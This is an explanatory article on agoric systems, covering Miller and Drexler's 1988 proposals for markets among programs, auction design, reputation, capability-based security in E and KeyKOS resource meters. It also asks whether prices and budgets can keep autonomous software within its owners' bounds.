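# Agoric systems: markets among programs, and whether they can keep autonomous software within bounds

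## What agoric systems are and where the idea came from

An agoric system is a software system in which programs buy processor time, storage and services from one another and sell services of their own. The underlying software stops any program from taking anything it hasn't bought or been given. The name comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting place and marketplace. Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist, and K. Eric Drexler, an engineer better known for his work on nanotechnology, set out the idea in three 1988 papers.

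In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) define an agoric system as one that uses market mechanisms and rests on foundations that protect and transfer information, access and resources among programs. Information here means a program's contents, access means the ability to communicate with another program, and resources are things like a block of memory or a slice of processor time. The protection is called encapsulation, and it means that one program cannot read or alter another's contents, or use its resources, without consent. Prices depend on this protection, because a program that could take memory without consent would have no reason to pay for it.

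The same paper sketches how such a system might run. Every machine resource has an owner, who charges programs for using it. A program passes those charges on to the program it serves, and may add a royalty to earn a profit. The person who wanted the work done ultimately pays all the charges.

In a hypothetical example, a dispatcher asks a route-planning program to plan tomorrow's deliveries. The planner pays 3 units for processor time and 4 units to a map database for distances. The database spends 3 of its 4 units on storage and processing and keeps 1 as a royalty. The planner adds its own royalty of 1 and charges the dispatcher 8. The machine owners receive 6 of those units, and the people who wrote the two programs receive 2.

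If the dispatcher owns the machines and both programs, the 8 units come back to the dispatcher. Keeping the accounts takes some computing time, but it gives the owner a record of what each part of the job cost. Miller and Drexler say this information will help coordinate the work, though they add "one hopes" in brackets. They also knew their readers would remember the accounts on old time-sharing computers, and people begging for hundreds of dollars of machine time to edit a document late at night. Their aim was to have programs charge each other, and the machine charge the programs, rather than to charge people.

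### Objects, open systems and prices

The traders in this market are *objects*. Miller and Drexler use the word for any program, small or large, that keeps its own state and interacts with others only through messages. Both a lookup table and a whole database can be objects. Programmers often use the word more narrowly, for a small piece of code in a particular style of language. An object can get something from another only by sending a request, which the other can refuse or answer with a price.

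An *open system* is a distributed system of evolving programs that serve different owners with different goals. A payroll program that one team writes and runs for one company is not an open system, however large it grows. The two differ in how far programs can be trusted, which *Markets and Computation* illustrates with Enterprise, Thomas Malone's system for sharing tasks among workstations on a network. A machine broadcast a request for help with a job, other machines replied with bids, and the job usually went to the one with the earliest estimated finish time. Enterprise had bidding but no prices, and its design relied on every machine being honest and working toward a common objective. Miller and Drexler thought this assumption was safe only within something like a single firm. When programs come from many authors, some of those authors will have reasons to take advantage of the rest.

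Agoric systems also rely on two ideas from economics. The *opportunity cost* of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. If a slice of processor time goes to a spell-checker instead of a simulation, the opportunity cost is whatever the simulation would have gained from running now. The spell-checker doesn't have that information, but a *price* can provide it. If other programs offer 9 for the slice, a program that values it at 4 should wait, and it doesn't need to have any information about who the others are or what they are computing. Similarly, an object that sells its output for more than it paid for its inputs is producing something worth more to the rest of the system than the resources it used, provided that prices track opportunity costs.

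### The second-price auction

Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, compared five kinds of auction for setting the price of processor time and chose a variant of the *second-price sealed-bid auction*. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits a fixed bid in secret, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids for a slice of processor time are 12, 9 and 5, the bidder who offered 12 gets the slice and pays 9.

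In exchange for the 3 units the seller seems to give away, the system gets honest bids. If the winner had to pay its own bid, as in a first-price auction, the bidder who values the slice at 12 would try to guess the next-highest bid and offer slightly more. If it guessed too low and offered 8.50, the slice would wrongly go to the bidder who values it at 9. Even a correct guess takes effort that doesn't benefit the system, and Drexler and Miller reject first-price auctions partly for that reason.

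Under the second-price rule, a bidder gains nothing by guessing what its rivals will bid. Let *v* be what the slice is worth to the bidder and *r* the highest rival bid. The bidder's own bid determines whether it wins, but not what it pays.

- If it bids exactly *v*, it wins whenever *r* is below *v* and gains *v* − *r*. Otherwise it gets nothing and pays nothing.
- If it bids more than *v*, the result changes only when *r* falls between *v* and the inflated bid. It then wins a slice for more than the slice is worth, and loses *r* − *v*.
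- If it bids less than *v*, the result changes only when *r* falls between the lowered bid and *v*. It then misses a slice that would have brought it *v* − *r*.

Bidding anything other than *v* never helps and sometimes hurts. In the example, the bidder who values the slice at 9 could win by bidding 13, but it would pay 12 and end up 3 worse off. So a program only needs to work out how much the slice is worth to it. If every bidder bids that amount, the price of 9 is also the opportunity cost of the slice, because 9 is what the slice was worth to the highest losing bidder.

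The argument assumes that bidders act separately and that the auctioneer is honest. Two programs with one owner could agree that the second will bid 1 instead of 9, and a dishonest auctioneer could invent a rival bid of 11.90. As evidence, Drexler and Miller cite laboratory experiments, with people rather than programs as bidders, in which second-price auctions and open auctions with rising bids gave similar results. Both led to efficient markets, while first-price sealed-bid auctions did less well.

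### From Sutherland's auction to the 1988 papers

Computer users had bid for machine time long before. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland published "A Futures Market in Computer Time", which describes an auction for time on a PDP-1, an early computer that several people had to share. How much money each user received depended on how important their project was. According to *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011), the users learned over time how to bid properly.

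Sutherland's system ran on paper. As Miller and Drexler describe it, users bid tokens for specific blocks of time, and a higher bid displaced a lower one. Someone who lost a popular block could try for a cheaper one at a less desirable hour. Users could not trade tokens with each other or lower a bid, and Miller and Drexler thought these restrictions made the system somewhat less flexible. The larger difference from an agoric system is that the bidders were people rather than programs, and they could buy only time on one machine.

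The idea of programs as participants came from Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at MIT. He had developed the actor model, in which a computation consists of separate entities that send each other messages and run without waiting for one another. Miller and Drexler took their rules for how objects interact from that work, and they cite Hewitt's essay "Offices are Open Systems" for the idea of an open system.

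The commercial side came from Xanadu, Ted Nelson's project for publishing linked documents worldwide, years before the web. Miller was working on it with Nelson by 1977. Xanadu was to charge readers a royalty each time they read a document, and if that document quoted another, the payment would be divided between the two. There would be no official index, but any reader could publish a guide to the public documents, and other readers could use it or write a better one. Miller and Drexler say they first encountered many of their central ideas through this project. They suggest thinking of an agoric system as a publishing medium whose linked items are active programs instead of passive text like Xanadu's.

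Miller described how the collaboration began in an interview that Agoric, a company he co-founded, later published. He met Drexler at a space conference in Princeton, in 1979 as far as he remembers, where Drexler was presenting a design for solar sails. Later, when Miller was explaining why encapsulation is so useful to programmers, Drexler remarked that it sounded like Friedrich Hayek's account of property rights. Hayek, an economist, had asked how people who know almost nothing of each other's plans avoid disrupting them. Part of his answer was that each person has exclusive control over some resources and can plan around those. Miller says that Drexler's remark, more than anything else, led to the agoric work. People often embellish stories when they retell them decades later, but the 1988 acknowledgments are consistent with this one. In them, Miller and Drexler thank Hewitt, Nelson and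 several others for the ideas behind the papers, "and most especially Friedrich Hayek".

The two men were also thinking about future hardware. *Markets and Computation* anticipates desktop machines, built by molecular manufacturing, with more computing power than a billion mainframes of the day. Miller recalls that central planning of computation seemed to them certain to fail at that scale. They began to explore computational markets in 1983, and their papers appeared in 1988 in *The Ecology of Computation*, edited by the physicist Bernardo Huberman. The book collected work on computing systems that had begun to resemble societies or ecosystems, with sections on general principles, working systems and programming languages.

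The three papers cover the subject at different levels. The 44-page *Markets and Computation* gives the overall design, from the security foundations up to a software market connected to the human economy. *Incentive Engineering* describes algorithms for one practical problem within that design, allocating processor time and storage. Drexler and Miller meant these algorithms to be good enough to start a market and replaceable by anything that worked better. They did not know at the time that economists already had a field for such problems, now called mechanism design.

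Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988) asks what kind of environment makes evolving programs more useful. It compares biological ecosystems, markets and EURISKO, an artificial intelligence program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could create and judge other rules of thumb. The paper favors what it calls a *direct market*, a market among programs in which the machine enforces the rules in advance. Human law can only catch and punish a thief afterwards, but a direct market is meant to make theft impossible, in the way that travel faster than light is impossible. Miller and Drexler offer many of their conclusions as hypotheses, to be tested by running a system and letting outsiders contribute programs to it.

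The 1988 papers describe a design for an agoric system, with algorithms for parts of it, but nobody had run such a system. The papers assume solutions to some of the hardest problems. Miller said in the Agoric interview that he and Drexler had assumed secure electronic money and very small payments without really exploring how to achieve them. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, where Miller was working in 1988, soon built a market of this general kind, called Spawn, for idle time on networked workstations.

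Miller spent most of the following decades on the foundations of agoric systems. He developed E, a programming language for secure cooperation between machines whose owners do not trust each other, and wrote at length on capabilities, the unforgeable references that give one program the right to use another. He also worked on smart contracts, agreements that software carries out, and spent some years at Google. He then became chief scientist of Agoric, which takes its name from the 1988 papers and builds a platform for such contracts.

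### The question of control

Miller and Drexler presented markets mainly as a way to coordinate software that has grown too complex for anyone to plan. Their design also limits each program, because a program that must pay for everything it uses can use only what it can afford. People now give money and computing accounts to software that acts unsupervised for long stretches, so whether prices and budgets can keep software within the bounds its owners set has become an interesting question in its own right.

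Miller and Drexler argue that markets among programs can keep autonomous software within bounds if the foundations are secure enough that a program can get resources only by gift or trade. Most working systems rest on a rival view, that a central scheduler with fixed rules does the job better and with less machinery. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues are sympathetic to markets but begin by conceding that the idea has not caught on in practice. The two views overlap, because Miller and Drexler also expected central direction inside small groups of programs, where haggling would use up the gains from trade. A third view accepts the market but holds that it cannot govern itself, so people must set its rules and keep the power to stop it.

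## Miller and Drexler's case for markets among programs

On an ordinary computer, the operating system decides which program gets the fastest processor, which data stay in memory and which job waits, following rules its programmers wrote before anyone knew what the machine would be running. The people who wrote a job or need its results are the ones who know what it is worth and how much it would lose by waiting. On a large network there may be thousands of them. *Markets and Computation* argues that they should put this knowledge into their programs and let the programs decide, because fixed general rules for such a varied system seem "doomed to gross inefficiency".

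Proportional-share scheduling, one such fixed rule, gives each user a weight and a proportional share of the machine. In an example from *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, Alice has a weight of 2 and Bob a weight of 1 because Alice has to process twice as many queries, so she gets two-thirds of the machine. This works well while Alice's work is more important. But she still gets two-thirds when Bob has a client waiting for an answer and her programs are only clearing out unused memory.

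Miller and Drexler give an example with two jobs and two machines. The high-priority job proves theorems, and the lower-priority job simulates fluid flow. One machine, a VAX 780, has extra hardware for array calculations, while the other, a VAX 750, is slower and lacks it. Both jobs run faster on the 780, but the simulation gains far more. Enterprise, Malone's task-sharing system without prices, would give the 780 to the theorem prover because of its priority. In a market, the simulation could pay the theorem prover to move to the 750.

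An example with invented numbers shows why both programs would agree to swap machines. Suppose the theorem prover's results are worth 20 on the 780 and 18 on the 750, while the simulation's are worth 15 on the 780 and only 2 on the 750. Allocation by priority yields 20 + 2 = 22, and swapping yields 18 + 15 = 33. The theorem prover loses 2 by moving and the simulation gains 13, so both are better off if the simulation pays the theorem prover any amount between 2 and 13. Nobody has to collect all four figures in one place.

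Prices allow many such deals among programs that never deal with each other directly. They discourage low-value uses and show which services other programs would buy more of. A program that makes a profit is adding value, as measured by what other programs will pay. But what they can pay depends on how much money they have. If the simulation had only 1 unit to spend, it could not pay for the move, however useful its results were.

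Malone (1988), in *What is Coordination Theory?*, pointed out another limit. Economists had long admired markets because traders needed to exchange only prices. But in computer networks that assign tasks by bidding, the machines also have to exchange descriptions of the tasks. Malone concluded that prices are enough only for standard commodities, which every buyer and seller already knows. A slice of time on a familiar processor is close to a standard commodity, but someone buying a route plan has to rely on a description, which may be false.

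Miller and Drexler saw no moral case for the freedom or dignity of simple programs. They thought it made sense to trust programs with decisions about resources only if incentives led the programs to serve the general interest. In their proposal, prices would provide those incentives.

Miller and Drexler also asked whether simple programs could trade, since human markets depend on intelligent people. Their evidence came from laboratory experiments with double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. The participants were people, but in some experiments they could only make and accept bids, the goods were abstract tokens, and nobody knew what the tokens were worth to anyone else. Prices still moved quickly to the level that is optimal in economic theory. Spencer Star then ran double auctions among programs with simple decision rules and got comparable efficiency. These results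 suggest that trading a standard good takes little intelligence, but they are weaker evidence about buying a service whose quality is hard to judge. Miller and Drexler expected simple programs to hire more sophisticated ones as agents for such purchases.

### Suckers, con men and TIT FOR TAT

Even a program that trades competently might gain more by cheating than by doing useful work. *Comparative Ecology* approaches this problem through evolution. The rules of the system determine which programs do well, and those programs get more resources and more copies. For each set of rules, the paper looks for the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a way of behaving that rivals cannot displace once it dominates the population. The idea comes from biology and requires no assumptions about the players' goals.

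Miller and Drexler start with the prisoner's dilemma. Two dealers who will never meet agree to swap goods by leaving bags for each other. Whatever the other dealer does, each does better by leaving an empty bag, so both leave empty bags and the trade fails. In the scored version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. When the same players play repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before, and defecting may no longer be the better choice.

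Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, invited game theorists to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated game, with matches averaging 200 moves. TIT FOR TAT, a simple program from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod then simulated a population in which successful strategies multiplied, and Miller and Drexler ran their own version with three strategies. Besides TIT FOR TAT, it included *suckers*, which keep cooperating with players that cheat them, and *con men*, which try to profit from that cooperation. Each strategy played all three in matches of 200 moves, and its score determined how many copies it had in the next generation.

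If suckers always cooperate and con men always defect, the payoffs produce these totals per match:

| Score of | against a sucker | against TIT FOR TAT | against a con man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucker | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| TIT FOR TAT | 600 | 600 | 199 |
| Con man | 1,000 | 204 | 200 |

Let *s*, *t* and *c* be the shares of suckers, TIT FOR TAT players and con men in the population. Con men score more than TIT FOR TAT players when 400*s* + *c* > 396*t*, which is roughly when suckers outnumber TIT FOR TAT players. In the simulation, suckers dominated at the start, so a few con men multiplied quickly and for a while became the largest group. But the con men reduced the number of suckers and so lost their advantage, and TIT FOR TAT then drove them to extinction.

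TIT FOR TAT can also take over a population of con men. With no suckers left, con men score more only if they outnumber TIT FOR TAT players by more than 396 to 1, so TIT FOR TAT needs only about a quarter of one percent of the population to start growing. Miller and Drexler concluded that the stable strategy in this game is to be "nice and retaliatory", which means never defecting first but punishing defection.

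Once the con men are gone, suckers and TIT FOR TAT players all score 600 in every match, so suckers could become the majority by chance, and con men could then prosper again. The game makes honesty easy to enforce because each player sees every defection immediately and without effort. Miller and Drexler chose the starting shares to illustrate their points, but they say the points hold when the conditions vary.

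### Predators and traders

Miller and Drexler used the same reasoning to compare biology with markets. *Comparative Ecology* sums up the stable strategy of biology as "teeth and armor". An animal has to eat other living things, and the animal it eats loses more than the predator gains. Predators therefore evolve better ways of catching prey, and prey evolve better ways of escaping. Plants also waste energy competing. Trees put much of it into tall trunks to reach the light above their neighbors, when they could all have stayed short and stored it as sugar or starch.

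In a market where nobody can take anything by force, a program must trade for what it needs. Living on gifts is not a stable strategy, because programs that give their goods away lose resources and influence. Both sides of a trade have reason to help it happen, so sellers advertise and buyers look for sellers, whereas prey do not look for predators. Sellers in the same industry do harm each other, but by competing to serve customers better.

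A seller can still cheat by taking the money and delivering something worthless. Miller and Drexler expected fraudulent sellers to do well at first in a new market, at the expense of careless buyers. Careful buyers would then prosper relative to careless ones, and fraudulent sellers would run out of customers. Honest sellers who were noticeably less productive than their rivals would also lose their customers. The surviving strategy would be "productive and wary", honest and useful as a seller and skeptical as a buyer.

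To support the comparison, Miller and Drexler point out that diagrams in ecology textbooks show who eats whom, while those in economics textbooks show who trades with whom. They admit that this proves nothing about the amount of cooperation or predation. A more serious difficulty is that human markets have courts, police and regulators as well as property, so their relative peacefulness is weak evidence for how programs would behave under only a few basic rules.

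The direct market that Miller and Drexler proposed for software also differs from human markets in how success spreads. If a firm prospers because of a good management method, the money goes to the firm's owners. The method cannot use that money to spread to more people, and copying it from one firm to another is slow and unreliable. In a direct market, a successful program receives the money and can use it to buy more processing power and make slightly altered copies of itself. Programs that design other programs can negotiate a share of what their creations earn.

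Miller and Drexler acknowledge that this makes a direct market more like biology than human markets are. They also compare it to "social darwinism", which they find acceptable because programs do not suffer when they go broke. But the faster profitable programs multiply, the more it matters that profit comes from useful work. *Comparative Ecology* describes the profit motive as doing what people will pay for, and also as cheating customers when one's reputation won't catch up.

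### Rules that programs cannot break

The claim that a market can control its members rests mainly on preventing violations rather than punishing them. Punishment works only if someone notices a theft, identifies the thief and imposes a penalty that deters the thief. A program that can reappear under a new name may escape punishment. In a direct market, the machine has no operation by which one program can take another's memory or money, so the protection holds whether a program is honest, badly written or malicious.

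The design enforces three kinds of rule in this way. Encapsulation protects property. Public-key cryptography, which lets anyone check a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, protects money and trademarks. It ensures that only a currency's own mint can issue it, and that when a program establishes a name, no other program can trade under it.

A machine can enforce a rule in advance only if it can tell, when a program acts, whether the action breaks the rule. It can check whether a program owns a block of memory, but to check whether a program has kept its promises, it would have to understand every language programs use to describe their services. *Comparative Ecology* therefore lists fraud among the problems that remain, along with monopoly, booms and slumps, and public goods, which benefit even those who haven't paid for them. Preventing monopoly would require defining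 an industry and unfair practice. For monopolies and slumps, Miller and Drexler suggest building markets without built-in remedies and observing what happens.

Miller and Drexler were more confident that markets among programs would not harm third parties. Factories pollute because nobody owns the air, but a computer can assign every unit of processor time, memory and network capacity to an owner. *Comparative Ecology* concludes that computation needs no equivalent of air or water, so nothing like pollution arises in these basic resources. That is plausible for the resources themselves, but it does not cover what programs do with them. Two programs could pay for every processor cycle they used to trade a list of stolen passwords, and the people whose passwords were stolen would still be harmed. Encapsulation, which protects programs in the market from each other, does not protect people outside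 it from the services those programs sell.

The same paper claims that absolute protection from force removes the problem of who will watch the watchers. This may be true for theft, since no police are needed to prevent it. But *Markets and Computation* says that two machines that distrust each other need a third, trusted by both, to act as a bank. The problem remains for that bank, and for the judges that programs need when they accuse each other of fraud.

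### Reputation and bonds

Miller and Drexler relied on reputation to protect against fraud, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why reputation depends so much on names. Over *n* moves against TIT FOR TAT, a con man who always defects scores *n* + 4, while two TIT FOR TAT players score 3*n* each. The con man is ahead by 5 to 3 after one move, the scores are equal after two, and cooperation does better from three onward. A program that changes its name after every deal can make each deal a first meeting and score 5 every time.

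*Markets and Computation* distinguishes negative reputation systems, which show buyers whom to avoid, from positive ones, which show them whom to seek out. Negative systems fail when new names are easy to get, because a cheat can drop its old name along with its record. Positive systems work as long as nobody can use another program's name, since a cheat that changes its name then has to start again with no reputation. Miller and Drexler therefore expected computational markets to rely on positive reputations.

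Honest newcomers also start with nothing. Miller and Drexler's solution is a performance bond, a sum that the newcomer deposits with a third party and loses if it fails to deliver. Suppose a newcomer could gain 10 by cheating and would have a 50 percent chance of getting caught. A bond of more than 20 would make the expected loss from cheating larger than the gain. Both sides have to trust someone to hold the money and someone to decide whether the work was good enough, and a bond of any size is ineffective if nobody can judge the work.

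Programs could also buy information about reputations. A rating service would pose as an ordinary customer, buy from a seller, and sell its findings. Since the seller could not tell inspectors from customers, it would have reason to treat everyone well. A buyer that expected to deal with a seller only once would benefit from other buyers' experience, and the seller would in effect be playing a repeated game with the whole community. *Markets and Computation* acknowledges that this method, too, works only when the inspector can judge the quality of what it buys.

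### Firms and honest programs

All this checking and bargaining costs something, and Miller and Drexler drew on the economist Ronald Coase to explain how such costs limit markets. In 1937 Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. He answered that using a market is expensive. Buyers and sellers have to find each other, negotiate, keep accounts and establish trust, while a manager inside a firm can just give an instruction. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler expect programs to form "firms" for the same reason. For very small exchanges, even keeping accounts costs more than it saves. For somewhat larger ones, accounts are useful for planning but negotiation is still too expensive. Only large exchanges justify full bargaining. Competition would settle where these thresholds lie, producing "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

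The thresholds should move as technology changes. *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets* (Malone, 1987) compared two types of hierarchy and two types of market by their costs of production, coordination and vulnerability. Malone argued in a 1988 paper that cheaper coordination would favor markets over firms, because high coordination costs are the main disadvantage of markets. He offered this as a prediction to test. If he was right, cheaper accounting would also let smaller programs trade with each other.

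Malone disagreed with Miller and Drexler about trust. In a 1986 chapter that *Markets and Computation* quotes, he noted that human traders need expensive contracts to protect themselves against opportunists, people who will exploit a deal if they can. He saw no reason why programmers could not build traders free of opportunism. A market of such programs would avoid much of the cost that leads people to form firms.

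Miller and Drexler replied that this might be true when one person or team writes all the programs and the programs do not evolve. Otherwise their objection to Enterprise applied here too, since the many people writing for an open system can write programs that take advantage of others for their authors' benefit. Some programs might also come from automated evolution, as in EURISKO, with market success as the only constraint.

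For open systems, this is the stronger argument. One honest programmer cannot make everyone else's programs honest, and evolution will spread a program that cheats profitably even if nobody intended it to cheat. Malone's assumption remains reasonable for an organization that writes and controls all its own software. He may not have meant it to go much further, since his 1988 paper lists how serious conflicts of interest affect different allocation methods as a question for research.

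### Who judges, and who makes the rules

Even honest sellers and secure property do not guarantee good results, because programs compete to satisfy whoever is paying. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler concede that a productive program may unwittingly support a wasteful one, but they expect competition to help weed out such waste. Sometimes it would. If a route planner buys its distances from a bad map database, its deliveries run late, and the dispatcher can switch to a planner with a better supplier. But a person who pays for a summary of medical research may be unable to tell what it left out. A program that writes convincing summaries cheaply could then take customers from one that reads the research carefully. Miller and Drexler made human users the final judges of the market's output, so the market can detect such failures only as well as those users, or the experts they hire,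 can.

For problems that need more complicated rules, *Comparative Ecology* considers letting programs vote, but one vote per program would immediately produce vast numbers of programs that existed only to vote. Miller and Drexler preferred competition between sets of rules. Anyone could create a new legal environment, programs could choose where to operate, and the most-used environments would survive. They hoped these environments would come close to the legal scholar Richard Epstein's principle that anyone made to give something up for the public good must receive benefits worth at least as much. If no such system worked well, the simple market rules would remain.

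Miller and Drexler cite nations, diversified corporations, and stock and commodity exchanges as evidence that rule systems already compete in this way. But according to *Exchanges*, a study of how such institutions make their rules, exchanges have had little success adopting rules that would make trading more efficient when those rules would also shift large profits from some participants to others. Such conflicts have hampered their efforts against manipulation and fraud, and governments have become an important part of how the markets operate. Owners of trading programs would have the same reasons to resist a rule that cost them money.

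## Capabilities as property rights for programs

Trade in information depends on encapsulation just as trade in memory does. If a route planner can read a map database's memory, it can copy the distances without paying, and the database's author earns nothing. *Markets and Computation* adds that a program needs protection from tampering. If others can change its contents, nobody can rely on its future behavior, so it has little to sell.

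Programmers had already invented encapsulation to stop one part of a large program from changing data that another part depended on. This kept happening because the people who wrote the two parts did not know each other's plans. Miller and Drexler compared encapsulation to property rights because it prevented this interference.

### How one program comes to reach another

A program can use another only if it holds a capability, or unforgeable reference, to it. In the 1988 design, object A can get access to object B in only three ways:

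- A's creator already had access to B and gave it to A at the start.
- An object that already has access to B sends it to A in a message.
- A creates B.

Suppose a company's machine runs a dispatcher program, a route planner and a map database. The company's startup program can reach the database and gives the dispatcher that access when creating it. The dispatcher then creates the planner, so it can send the planner messages. The planner cannot yet reach the database, even if the planner's author knows the database's name. It gets access only when the dispatcher sends it a message containing a reference to the database. This access runs in one direction, so the planner has to include a way for the database to reply with each request.

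The machine also holds a payroll file. The planner can reach it only if an object that already has access to the file passes that access on, and the dispatcher has none to pass. On most computers, by contrast, a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it. If an accountant started the planner there, it could open the payroll file by name.

These rules cover references, but a program can also have effects through other programs. If the planner can send questions to a reporting program that reads the payroll file and answers anyone, the planner can learn the salaries without holding a reference to the file. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), therefore defines a program's authority as the set of effects it could cause. Working out that authority requires knowing what the intermediate programs will do, as well as who holds which reference.

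Intermediate programs can also reduce authority, which helps answer an old criticism. Security researchers had published proofs that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies, such as revocation (taking back access) and confinement (stopping a program from leaking what it has received). Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, reply that these proofs considered only the arrangement of references and ignored the programs between them. For example, instead of giving the planner the database itself, the dispatcher can give it a small program that forwards each request until the dispatcher tells it to stop. After that, the planner still holds its reference to the forwarding program but can no longer use it to reach the database.

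### Why an interpreter cannot add security

The rules hold only if no program can get around them, so it matters which layer of the system enforces them. An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. Since almost any programming language can imitate any other, it might seem that writing an interpreter for a secure language on top of an insecure system could make the system safe.

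Miller and Drexler explain that this fails because security consists of things that programs are unable to do, and adding an interpreter does not remove any ability from the system underneath. Suppose the system lets every program write to any memory address, and the interpreter stores one of its programs' bank balances at address 5,000. The programs inside the interpreter cannot overwrite that balance, because their language has no instruction for writing to an address. But a program running beside the interpreter can write a new number there.

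The interpreter would be enough if every untrusted program ran inside it, which is roughly how web browsers treat the scripts in web pages. Security would then depend on the interpreter having no flaws. Miller's thesis calls whatever layer enforces the rules a *platform*, and notes that a platform is a central point of failure for every program running on it. A network can reduce this risk because its machines can run on different platforms, so a flaw in one need not expose the others.

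### Rights and money in E

E, the language in which Miller worked out these ideas, began at a company called Electric Communities, which released it as open source when its business plans changed. An example from the thesis shows how finely E can divide a right. A function creates a hidden number and two objects that share it, one that can only add 1 and one that can only subtract 1. Trying to add through the second object produces an error. Since no outside program can get a reference to the number, the owner can let one customer count up and another count down without letting either set the number directly.

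A capability cannot serve directly as money, because a program that passes on a reference can keep using it, whereas a buyer has to give up the money it spends. *Capability-Based Financial Instruments* (Miller, Morningstar and Frantz, 2000) uses ordinary capabilities to build money that the buyer gives up on spending, in about 25 lines of the programming language E.

Their design has a *mint*, which issues a currency, and *purses*, each with a hidden balance. Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint* is a later version that its developers describe as a classic example of object capabilities. According to its documentation, the mint can create a purse with any starting balance. A purse can report its balance, create a new empty purse for the same currency, and take a deposit of a stated amount from another purse.

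Suppose the route planner has 20 units, the map database has 50, and the planner wants to pay 4 for a set of distances.

| Step | Planner's purse | Payment purse | Database's purse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner creates an empty purse | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| The planner deposits 4 from its own purse into the new one | 16 | 4 | 50 |
| The planner sends the new purse to the database with its request | 16 | 4 | 50 |
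| The database deposits 4 from the new purse into its own | 16 | 0 | 54 |

The total stays at 70 throughout. The planner makes a separate purse for the payment because the database could withdraw all 20 units if the planner sent its main purse. The database should not start work just because the payment purse reports a balance of 4, since the planner still has a reference to that purse and could take the money back. Once the deposit into the database's own purse succeeds, the planner can no longer take the money back.

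The planner might also try to send a fake purse, written to report a balance of a million. A deposit therefore has to fail unless the other purse comes from the same mint and holds enough money. With this check, the planner and the database don't need to trust each other, but both need to trust the mint. Anyone with a reference to the mint itself can create money, so its owner has to keep that reference private.

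Miller and colleagues wanted capabilities to support contracts as well as payments. They argued that every new kind of agreement between parties who distrust each other seemed to need its own cryptographic protocol, and that designing one each time was too hard and expensive. Capabilities were meant to save that effort, much as standard logic gates let engineers build digital circuits without redoing the underlying electronics. Their main example was a covered call option, which gives its buyer the right to purchase an asset at a fixed price from a seller who has set the asset aside. The programmer writes the option without any cryptography, and Miller and colleagues explain how E turns it into a cryptographic protocol among five mutually suspicious parties.

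Miller and others later brought the same rules to JavaScript, the language of web pages. In ordinary JavaScript, any code can alter built-in objects that all other code relies on. Hardened JavaScript freezes those objects and lets a program access things outside itself only through the references it receives. Agoric, Miller's company, uses this language for the contracts on its platform. Kate Sills illustrates the value of restricting access with the case of event-stream, a widely used JavaScript package. In 2018 an attacker added code to it that tried to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet program. Sills argues that giving each package only the access it needed would have prevented the theft. A package for handling streams of data does not need to read a wallet's keys or use the network.

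### Processor time and memory

A program with no access to another's data can still harm it by using up the machine's resources. *Markets and Computation* gives the example of a round-robin scheduler, which gives every running program an equal turn. If ten programs are running, each gets a tenth of the processor. But if one of them starts nine copies of itself, there are nineteen programs, and the original and its copies get ten of every nineteen turns. It can do this without permission from the other nine programs, whose shares each drop from 10 percent of the processor to about 5 percent.

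E does not prevent this kind of harm among programs that run close together. Miller's thesis distinguishes two standards for a program that serves several clients. A program is *defensively correct* if it keeps serving well-behaved clients properly no matter what its other clients do. It is *defensively consistent* if it never gives well-behaved clients a wrong result, though a misbehaving client may stop it from giving them any result. E is designed for defensive consistency and for what the thesis calls "defensive progress up to resource exhaustion".

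The exception is large because basic operations in E use memory without the programmer asking for it, so any object can exhaust the memory it shares with its neighbors. An object can also use up their shared processor time with an infinite loop. E groups objects into units called *vats*, which are similar to operating system processes, and Miller says a vat is the smallest unit on which anyone could practically enforce resource limits. Even between vats, he considers full defensive correctness out of reach in E and leaves it to future research.

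For an agoric system, this means a machine's owner could cap or charge a whole vat, but not each object in it. If two competing sellers shared a vat, their money and data would be safe, but either could still halt the other. Miller argues that an attacker often has more to gain from corrupting a service than from blocking it, and that victims notice a blocked service sooner. Giving priority to preventing corruption is reasonable for most software, but it is less reassuring in a market, where a seller can profit just by making a rival miss its deadlines.

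An operating system called KeyKOS had already gone further. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, began developing it in 1975. According to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, the company needed to serve customers who distrusted each other, run around the clock, and keep more accurate accounts than any existing system could. KeyKOS began running customers' work in January 1983.

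KeyKOS uses capabilities, called *keys*, for processor time and storage as well as for access. Every running process must hold a key to a *meter*, which gives it the right to run for a certain amount of time. The system starts with one meter that covers all future time, and meters can be divided into submeters. A *space bank* does the same for storage. A department that has bought a megabyte gets a key to a space bank holding 256 pages of 4 kilobytes each, and space banks can be divided too.

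A program that made nine copies of itself, the trick that defeats a round-robin scheduler, would gain nothing here, because each copy would need a meter and the program could give its copies only time that it already held. A meter limits how much time a process may use but does not determine when the process runs, so 3 seconds on a meter are not guaranteed to be 3 seconds in a row. Separate scheduling programs can decide when each process runs, by whatever policy the owner prefers.

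KeyKOS therefore enforced property rights in computing resources, though its meters and space banks did not set prices. Bomberger and colleagues report that several machines ran for more than three years, through power failures, without a logical interruption of service. These are the developers' own figures for a product they were selling, but they come from commercial use. The 1988 papers still listed resource accounting as an open problem. At the time, Miller and Drexler knew of no programming language for open systems that let programs own and trade basic resources. Yeshayahu Artsy's operating system design did allow this, but not yet across a network.

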